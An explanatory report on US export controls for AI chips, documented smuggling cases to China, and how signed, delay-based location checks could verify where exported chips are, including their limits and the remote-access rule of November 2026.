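# Verifying where exported AI chips are: the Chip Security Act, chipmakers' tracking software, and their use for international AI agreements

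## Why does the United States want to know where exported AI chips are?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units, or GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia, which can do the many simultaneous calculations that training a large model requires. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence for sending the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers have sent some there without one. One proposed response to the smuggling is location verification, which means any method of checking that a chip is in the place its owner has reported or the place listed on its export licence. Since 2025 members of Congress have tried to make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips through a bill, the Chip Security Act, which was not law as of 4 December 2026. Nvidia has meanwhile written software that estimates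 where its chips are.

### What the export rules forbid

Very few companies can make these chips. Each contains billions of transistors and needs specialised memory that is in short supply, according to ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Big technology companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. A country cut off from Nvidia has trouble finding a substitute. In 2025, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, was still far better than anything China could produce. Chinese firms were reportedly trying to triple their output within a year.

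US officials worry most about military use. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in a Houston smuggling case, said the chips can be used to design weapons, operate drones and analyse intelligence, and distinguished these uses from AI "like ChatGPT or Google's Gemini", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Military and civilian AI can rely on the same kind of hardware. ChatGPT also ran on Nvidia chips when OpenAI launched it, and whoever has a rack of them can choose what to train.

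The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. An exporter needs a licence from the department to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China or Hong Kong. The rules also cover chips made in foreign factories, which is important because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that it considers a risk to national security. A company on the list needs a licence to obtain American goods, which BIS refuses by default.

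The US government has changed its limits on AI chip exports several times. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden-era limits on sales to a wide range of countries, and in August it announced a deal to let Nvidia and AMD sell in China in return for 15% of the sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a model one generation behind Blackwell, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 a BIS rule opened the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. On 19 November 2026 BIS began to require licences for high-end chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is a US company or its subsidiary. So whether a server is legal depends on the country it is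 in, the company that holds it and the date of the sale, of which only the date is easy to establish afterwards.

BIS has little money for finding out where exported chips are. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe an agency with a relatively small budget and outdated technology. They think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would not close the gap, even if approved. By comparison, US prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring diverted servers worth about $510 million in roughly three weeks. Money is not the only constraint. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) states that the Commerce Department added no company to the Entity List between October 2025 and late November 2026, and that Reuters reported in June that the department was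 holding off on listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, among others.

### How the seller loses sight of a chip

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that the export rules forbid. It usually starts with an ordinary sale. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which build them into machines. Some server makers sell directly to data centre operators. Others sell through a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which supply a much larger and looser network of small resellers around the world.

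Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the usual smuggling pattern to Transformer: a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. US prosecutors allege a version of this in the Super Micro case. They say a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from an American manufacturer, and the servers passed through the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The conspirators then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

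Nvidia never sells to a Chinese buyer in such a chain, and it has fairly few legal duties after the first sale. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's actions only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, an exporter must inquire when a transaction raises a warning sign, and it may not deliberately avoid information. But a buyer with a tidy website and a plausible data-centre lease may raise no warning sign. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, though Avellar and Grunewald point out that enforcing it against them may require company records and inspections abroad, which depend on other governments' cooperation.

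A chipmaker's sales records do little to show where its chips are. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year it reported in February 2025, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. But a Singaporean minister told Parliament that month that the products Nvidia physically delivered there came to less than 1% of its revenue, as The Business Times reported in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. The difference doesn't necessarily mean anything improper happened, because a company can be billed in one country and receive the goods in another. Nvidia has since classified revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which doesn't show where the chips are either.

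Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that data centres often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. According to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*, he said smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

### How much has reached China

The strongest evidence of smuggling is the guilty plea of Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global, in a case that a federal court unsealed in December 2025. The company had been inactive for ten years. Between October 2024 and May 2025 it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Prosecutors said that more than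 $50 million in wire transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China paid for the scheme. Hsu inspected the first batch on 12 November 2024 and sent shipping papers that listed the chips as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and then went on to Hong Kong. The $160.8 million includes chips that never left the United States, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

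The Super Micro case is far bigger and only partly resolved. Prosecutors charged three men in March 2026: a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, his trial is set for 2 November 2026, and the manager is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

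Prosecutors say that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the ring diverted at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Press reports often call this a $2.5 billion smuggling case, but that figure is the value of the servers the company bought. Sun's plea leaves no serious doubt that there was a conspiracy, but it does not by itself establish how many servers crossed the border.

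Other prosecutions involve smaller or less certain amounts. Federal agents seized more than $30 million in equipment in New Jersey after an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Prosecutors charged two men in separate schemes involving the seized chips. Police in California arrested a technology executive in a case involving $300 million in Nvidia servers, and Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over Blackwell-generation B300 chips.

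By November 2026, prosecutors in Singapore had charged five people and six companies, two of which bought 917 servers worth more than $100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The charges are for fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors mainly accuse a group of companies called Aperia of falsely telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus that it would be the end user of the servers, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia chips case*. The servers went on to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister said in 2025 that it was unclear whether Malaysia was their final destination, and the authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. Even if prosecutors prove every charge, they will have shown that buyers lied to get servers, but not that the servers are in China.

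Of the suspected diversion cases, the one involving the most money is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that it bought about $4.6 billion in Nvidia equipment, by Bloomberg's reading of trade records, and rented much of it to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The export rules have not so far covered renting computing time to a Chinese firm, but moving the machines to China would break them. US officials have been looking into whether that happened since 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

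Huang explained that decision to senators by saying that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". BIS put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS based the listing on risk and did not have to prove that any server had been diverted. The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but has charged nobody at Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

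The larger estimates come from journalists, whose reports no court has tested. The *Financial Times* found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months through Southeast Asian ports, and *New York Times* reporters found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, according to Transformer.

Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being diverted. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion, and that November he told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" to China. Senators read that interview back to him at a December 2026 hearing, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. By then he had changed his position. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's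 Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public admission.

Huang conceded less than the headlines suggest. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that it had found no evidence against Megaspeed. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he also defended an argument Nvidia made when it applied for export licences, that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That argument is about how much diversion matters, so a count of smuggled servers would not refute it.

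Adding these sums together would be misleading because they mix purchases, attempted purchases and actual diversion. A fair reading is that tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips certainly reached China illegally, and that the real figure is probably many times larger. The known cases are those where something went wrong for someone involved, as when agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta, an anonymous tip reached the Singapore authorities, and a customer was slow to open its boxes. No one learned of the diversion from the chips themselves in any of these cases.

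### Which chip is it?

Export enforcement is one reason to want that information, and an agreement between states to limit AI development would be another. If governments agreed to cap the size of training runs or to pause them, each would want to know that the others had no undeclared data centres, and nobody declares diverted chips. Avellar and Grunewald argue that chip exports offer a chance to test methods that such an agreement could later use. The political setting would be very different, because one state uses export checks to find out what people in another are doing, whereas a treaty needs joint verification, meaning checks that rival states both accept as evidence that everyone is keeping the agreement.

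A location check must first establish which chip is being checked. Labels are weak evidence of that. Prosecutors say the Super Micro conspirators moved serial-number stickers onto dummy machines to fool an inspector. Modern AI chips carry something much harder to move, a secret number unique to each chip, called a cryptographic key. The key sits in a protected circuit that can use it but is designed never to release it. The manufacturer can give the matching public key to anyone who needs to check the chip.

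Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity, and often of the software it runs. A verifier sends the chip a new random number, which the chip combines with its secret key to produce a digital signature. The verifier can use the matching public key to confirm that only the holder of the secret key could have produced the signature. Because the number is new, nobody can have recorded the right answer in advance. The chip can also sign a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which the verifier compares with the fingerprint of an approved version.

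Verification depends entirely on a chip's secret key and the protected circuit around it, which engineers call its root of trust. No deeper safeguard would catch a failure in either. If someone extracts the key from a chip in Kuala Lumpur, any computer with a copy can answer as if it were that chip. The verifier must also trust whoever installed the key and published the matching public key, which for an Nvidia chip is Nvidia. BIS may be willing to trust an American company, but a Chinese inspector probably would not be.

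James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the keys are already in its processors. A chip's signature is equally valid whether the chip is in Malaysia or Shenzhen, so a verifier has to work out the location from something else. The most developed idea is to time how long the chip takes to reply.

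## How can the delay of a signal show where a chip is?

No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a message very quickly must be close to whoever sent it. In a delay-based check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and measures the round-trip time between sending it and receiving the reply. This time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Before anyone applied such checks to AI chips, computer scientists had worked on them for years, mostly to catch cloud companies that moved customers' data abroad in breach of their contracts. In April 2024, two researchers, Brass and Aarne, proposed the method for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

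### What happens in a single check

Suppose an export licence places an H100 in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. One check has four steps:

1. The landmark generates a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The signature travels back, and the landmark stops the clock when it arrives.
4. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's public key.

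As in any attestation, the new number makes recorded answers useless. In a timed check, it also prevents the chip from signing before the message arrives.

The signature prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place. The owner could leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the message, but that computer doesn't have the key. It would have to forward the number to Shenzhen, wait for the chip to sign it and send the signature on to Singapore, which would add to the delay the landmark measures. The signature check only works if the key stays inside the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract it.

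Each chip has its own key, so an owner also can't keep one H100 in Kuala Lumpur and use it to respond for a hundred others elsewhere.

The landmark does all the timing, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock. In the simplest version Brass and Aarne describe, the chip puts the current time in its message. But they warn that an accurate clock on the chip brings its own security problems, and say the landmark's clock should be enough.

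### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in the glass of an optical fibre. If a chip is d kilometres from the landmark, the message has to cover at least d kilometres on the way out, and the reply has to cover at least d kilometres on the way back. By fibre, the round trip therefore takes at least 2d/200 milliseconds. So if the landmark measures a round trip of t milliseconds,

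d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t

Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. Brass and Aarne's formula multiplies the one-way time by 200, which gives the same limit. The limit holds even if the two legs take different times or follow different routes, because neither can be shorter than the direct distance.

The formula gives an upper limit on distance because any other delay makes a message arrive later. Cables go around mountains and seas, and internet companies route traffic according to their contracts and equipment, which may not give the shortest path. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to a server in New York that might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It would travel about 11,050 km to reach a place 7,500 km away. A check based on that trip would set the limit at 11,050 km or more, which is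 correct but not very informative.

A slow reply therefore doesn't show where the chip is. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a limit of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply slower than 200 milliseconds can't rule out any location.

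The owner can also slow the reply on purpose, but can't easily speed it up. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by a company that sells location software, calls it "physically impossible" to make a chip appear closer than it is. That is true if the formula uses the speed of light in a vacuum, but not quite true if it uses the speed in fibre, because radio and laser links carry signals faster than glass does. Brass and Aarne suggest switching to 300 km per millisecond if this becomes a serious concern. The limit would then be 150t, which no technology could beat, but more chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the check. From a moderate amount of testing with real network times, they think that could happen in more than half of cases.

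### A landmark in Singapore

Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 3 milliseconds to travel by fibre to the H100 there and back. If the landmark measures 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 800 km of Singapore. Detours, network equipment and signing took up the other 5 milliseconds, and the 800 km limit holds however that time was divided among them.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Even over a straight laser link through empty space it would take about 17 milliseconds, so the 8-millisecond reply cannot have come from Shenzhen.

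It may not have come from Kuala Lumpur either. A circle of 800 km around Singapore takes in all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, and the owner could have moved the chip anywhere inside it. This doesn't matter for a rule that only bars chips from China. It matters more now that the United States requires licences for high-end chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, because moving a chip from one of these countries to another could break the rules even if the chip stays inside the circle.

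If the reply instead takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen. But a chip that never left Kuala Lumpur could also take 30 milliseconds to reply on a busy or badly routed connection, so the delay doesn't show that the chip was moved. Brass and Aarne recommend a fixed cut-off, with officials investigating any chip that replies more slowly because it might be in a forbidden place. The cut-off depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden territory. From Singapore, that is China's southern island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, which gives a cut-off of about 20 milliseconds by fibre.

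Brass and Aarne work through a similar case with real network times, in which a Japanese company buys a chip and the landmark is in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, a message takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, a message takes 24.24 milliseconds each way and the limit rises to 4,848 km. Shanghai is within that distance, so the chip warrants an investigation. North Korea is close enough to Osaka to fall within even the 933 km limit, but Brass and Aarne dismiss that possibility because a chip in a country with so little internet access could hardly reply that fast.

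The Tokyo result depends on the assumed signal speed. Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, so more than half of the measured time had nothing to do with distance. If signals are assumed to travel at 300 km per millisecond, the limit rises from 933 km to about 1,400 km, which is just enough to include Shanghai, and a chip that really is in Tokyo would no longer pass. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, because a chip across town could reply in a millisecond or two.

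Landmarks therefore belong near the places where chips are supposed to be. The method lets honest owners prove that their chips are in permitted places, and it treats chips without such proof as suspect. A landmark in Shenzhen would be unlikely to catch a smuggled chip. A quick reply would prove that the chip was nearby, but a smuggler would delay every reply, and the Chinese authorities could tamper with the server.

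### When the border is close

The Singapore example is easy because a wide sea separates the landmark from China. Most of the difficult cases involve borders. Brass and Aarne mention Gdansk in Poland, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A signal takes one millisecond to travel that distance and back, so a landmark in Gdansk can rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply arrives in less time. Ordinary network delays may well lengthen the reply time to 3 milliseconds whether the chip is in Gdansk or has been smuggled to Kaliningrad, and then the delay doesn't show which.

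Seoul is harder still, because the nearest North Korean territory is roughly 40 km from the city centre, and a signal's round trip over that distance takes 0.4 milliseconds. If the landmark and the chip are 10 km apart within the city, the round trip between them takes 0.1 milliseconds, which leaves 0.3 milliseconds for every switch along the way and for the chip to sign. Even an excellent network connection could fail this test.

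At these distances, signing can take up most of the measured delay. The landmark measures only the total of signing and travel time, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the circle for a chip in the next room would have a radius of 2,000 km. The verifier could subtract the normal signing time, but only if it is sure that no chip can sign faster. If it subtracted 20 milliseconds and a smuggler found a way to sign in 5, the chip could be up to 1,500 km beyond the calculated limit.

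Another solution is to put the landmark near the chip. In a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Representative Bill Foster, a House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, described a "trusted sentinel module", an electronic device at a known location that exchanges rapid signed messages with nearby GPUs. Over such short distances, a fraction of a millisecond is enough. But someone would have to install these modules in or near foreign data centres and make sure that nobody moved them.

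### What more landmarks add

The delay measured from each landmark gives a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. If the delay from Singapore shows that the chip is within 800 km and the delay from Kuala Lumpur shows that it is within 200 km, the chip is in the area where the two circles overlap. Adding a landmark that reports accurate delays can shrink this area but never enlarge it. If the new landmark's connection is slow, its circle may be too large to shrink the area.

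The precision depends on how closely the landmarks are spaced. A chip 300 km from a landmark needs at least 3 milliseconds to answer, so that landmark can never place the chip within a radius smaller than 300 km. Circles around landmarks on opposite sides of the chip can overlap in a smaller area, but ordinary network delays widen every circle. In practice, the nearest landmark narrows down the chip's location the most.

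Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on GPUs that they rented from cloud providers. They first measured the delay between a machine in Sofia and 30 landmarks around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out Singapore, Mumbai and New York, but not Reykjavik. They blame the large radius on indirect routes and on network equipment that gives low priority to the kind of message they used.

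Alpay and Alpay got much better results when they had many public measuring devices send messages to the machine instead. For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 169 devices got a reply. The nearest got one in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was within 79 km of that device. The combined measurements put the chip within 44 km of where the provider said it was. For an older chip, the V100, the reply to the nearest device showed only that the chip was within 298 km, and the combined estimate was within 270 km of the stated site. Alpay and Alpay used the same method for both chips and attribute the difference to how close the measuring devices were.

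These figures are the most useful published evidence on precision, but they have two limitations. First, the devices timed replies from the computer that housed the GPU, and the GPU did not sign them, so the experiment tested whether delays can show location but not whether the method is secure. Second, the 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried to rule out all failed the test for both chips, but they were scattered across the globe. Distant places such as Sofia and Singapore are much easier to tell apart than nearby ones such as Gdansk and Kaliningrad.

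One of the 169 devices reported a reply time of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible because its registered location was too far away. Its owner had presumably recorded the wrong position. An error like this would put a small circle in the wrong place and exclude the chip's true location. Alpay and Alpay looked for the position that agreed with the most devices and discarded the one that didn't fit. GeoComply suggests having landmarks check one another's positions with the same timed messages. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a system that combines delays from many landmarks, tolerates some that deliberately report false data.

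Network congestion is easier to deal with. An unsigned outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on Brass and Aarne's proposal and draws on interviews with seven academics. It proposes that each landmark send about 20 messages in a row and use the fastest reply rather than the average. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest reply is the least distorted and still gives a valid limit on the chip's distance. The outline also recommends repeating the check over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the results stay suspicious.

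Calibration can make the circles much smaller, but also less certain. Landmarks send messages to one another over known distances to measure how far a message usually travels in a given time. The method in the unsigned outline replaces the speed of light with a curve that about 95% of these observations fall below. The resulting limit is statistical rather than physical, so a chip with an unusually fast connection can be outside the circle even if its owner is honest. A smuggler can also exploit this by renting a private fibre line with few stops, which can carry messages faster than the internet normally does.

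Most of the impressive accuracy figures come from methods that estimate a position in this way. BFT-PoLoc locates a computer within 100 km across much of the area it covers. The unsigned outline says this took 450 landmarks in the United States, and that another team achieved similar accuracy in Europe with 80. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes further techniques that use past measurements to find the most probable location. It concludes that network-based methods can support other evidence but are not sufficient on their own. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives the method a general precision of about 50 miles (80 km). Alpay and Alpay's results suggest that this is realistic where landmarks are dense, as for the B200, but optimistic elsewhere, as for the V100.

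### What Brass and Aarne proposed

Brass and Aarne distinguished between finding a chip whose location is unknown and confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country, two problems that other work had tended to treat as one. They think delay checks cannot reliably find a chip against a capable opponent, who can add delays or use faster lines to shift the estimated position. Confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country is much easier, because it needs only one landmark close enough to the chip and far enough from the border. They recommended adding a check of this second kind to AI chips as soon as possible.

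Their rule for placing landmarks follows from the formula. A site has adequate coverage if the nearest restricted territory is farther away than the maximum distance implied by a normal reply time. By this rule, a few landmarks each would probably cover North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each large city or small region would need its own landmark. Brass and Aarne estimate that the world would need several dozen landmarks at most.

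AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives a higher figure, citing research that fewer than 500 landmarks would provide good accuracy worldwide. The two figures don't really conflict, since locating a chip takes more landmarks than ruling out a location.

The landmarks are ordinary servers in well-connected data centres, running little besides the software for the checks. Brass and Aarne would pair them with a central registry that records who owns each chip and where it should be. A smuggler would then need chips registered close to their real location, because a position a few hundred kilometres away is easier to fake than one on another continent. The registry would also record how long each chip takes to reply. If a chip's replies had always taken 5 milliseconds and suddenly took 40, someone could investigate, although the cause might only be a change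 in the data centre's network.

Brass and Aarne left open who should run the checks, but named BIS and the chipmakers as candidates. They also stressed that nobody could use the system to watch a chip without its owner's cooperation. Data centre firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the owner has to let the landmark's messages through. They describe the system as a way for owners to make claims about their chips that others can verify. An owner who refuses to cooperate, like one whose chip replies too slowly, hasn't shown where the chip is, so the method needs some penalty for refusing. The method's other weaknesses and its costs depend a good deal on who owns the chip.

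### Why not use GPS or internet addresses?

GPS is far more precise than a delay check, with errors of roughly 3 to 100 metres, but it is much easier to fake. A GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so the verifier has to trust both the signals and the report. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and researchers have built equipment that imitates them for about $200. A team from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. The signals also have trouble passing through the walls and metal of a data centre. Military signals are more secure but not available for this purpose, and Brass and Aarne doubt that receivers that resist false signals would fit on an AI chip. An internet address is weaker evidence than GPS, because databases only record where an address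 should be. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user can also disguise the address with a VPN or another intermediary. Both methods still have some use as a secondary check. The unsigned outline suggests that data centres near borders could install antennas for the authenticated signals of Galileo, the European satellite system.

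### What the chip already has

A delay check needs little new hardware. Its essential parts are the secret key and the protected circuit that uses it. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, reports that the H100's root of trust is on the chip. The chip also verifies its firmware in stages when it starts in confidential-computing mode, which protects data during processing. James Petrie, a compute security expert, told AI Frontiers that the key is small and difficult to remove because it is on the chip.

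Everything else is firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or ordinary software. The firmware has to let the protected circuit receive the landmark's random number and return a signature, and another program has to carry messages between the chip and the landmarks. Brass and Aarne think chipmakers could probably add this firmware with an update, since Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, agrees that it would not be much work. This matters for chips already in data centres, because chipmakers can update their firmware without having to add a new circuit, which would be impossible.

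Software is easier to alter than a circuit. But the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* points out that attestation can already show whether a chip has the latest security updates. A verifier could therefore refuse replies from a chip that isn't running the approved firmware.

A GPU doesn't connect to the internet directly, but through the server's main processor, or CPU. Intel's documentation for its own verification service describes a program on the server that collects the evidence from Nvidia's driver and sends it to the verifier. For a delay check, the unsigned outline says that the CPU should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed, and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials. If the GPU signed only once at the start, to save time, and the CPU answered the timed messages alone, the delay would show the distance to the CPU, and the GPU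 could be somewhere else. Either the GPU must take part in every timed reply, or something else must prove that the two are together. The outline notes that newer products with the CPU and GPU side by side make this easier.

Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has successfully prototyped a "rudimentary version" of delay-based location on Nvidia's H100 chip. According to Transformer, the demonstration used landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. Neither source names who ran it or gives its accuracy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also refers to working H100 prototypes, with no further detail.

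The demonstration does show that an H100 already on the market can take part in a delay check, and that the landmarks can be rented rather than purpose-built. But the unsigned outline advises against placing them in data centres that send traffic over a private network, as the largest cloud companies often do, because this can add delay unrelated to distance.

Nvidia's own location software also uses delays, measured to servers that Nvidia runs. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* gives no distance for its accuracy, only an Nvidia official's statement that it would be on par with other internet-based services. The H100 demonstration used the right chip, but no error was published for it. Alpay and Alpay did publish their errors, but no GPU had signed the replies they timed. A more convincing test would put H100s at sites that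 someone had checked in person, time their signed replies from landmarks at various distances, and publish how often honest chips failed.

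## What do delay checks miss, and how do they compare with inspections and paperwork?

Even a delay check that passed such a test would work only on a chip that is running and connected to a network. A server in a crate can't respond to a landmark, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method offers little help between export and installation. Smugglers usually act during that period. In the pattern that Grunewald described to Transformer, the shell company has no reason to plug in the GPUs before it sends them on to China.

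A missing reply becomes suspicious only when it is overdue. An honest buyer will eventually install the chip and let it reply, while a buyer who has sent it to Shenzhen can't get a fast reply from it. It is hard to decide how long to wait because, by Huang's account, servers can sit in their boxes for months. If the rules allowed three months, a ring like the one in the Super Micro case, which allegedly needed only about three weeks, could finish long before the first deadline, and the buyer might have disappeared by then. The chips would also keep working, since, as the news site Infobae points out in an article on the Chip Security Act, knowing where a processor is doesn't disable it. A missed deadline would give the seller and BIS a reason to refuse the next order and a date from which to start investigating.

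Some legitimately used chips also never respond to delay checks. Operators of sensitive data centres may keep their chips off the internet (air-gapping). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommends periodic in-person audits for these sites.

Delay checks also miss chips that smugglers have already taken to China, because whoever holds them has no reason to install firmware that would reveal where they are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled advanced AI chips in 2024 and 2025, far more than prosecutors have proved.

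### Using a chip without moving it

A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China. For example, it can rent time on servers in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model. Those servers would pass every delay check because they are where the licence says they should be. Hoefer (2025) used this as an argument against the Chip Security Act in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. A GPU in Singapore, he wrote, might be serving an American firm's cloud business, or a middleman linked to China might be using it with others to train models. If the equipment that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba stayed where Megaspeed said it was, a location check would have found nothing wrong.

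ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese companies rent about two-fifths of the country's AI computing power this way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

The practice grew out of a gap in the rules. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule left unclear whether renting out the chips counted. BIS had also advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

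On 19 November 2026 BIS closed much of this gap with the same interim final rule that introduced licences for chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. An interim final rule takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. Under the rule's remote-access provisions, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of computing speed. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, at 16,000 units per chip, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

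BIS counts data centres that share work as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Johor begins renting a Chinese firm more computing power than the limit, its operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to get one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), which works out to 17 February 2027.

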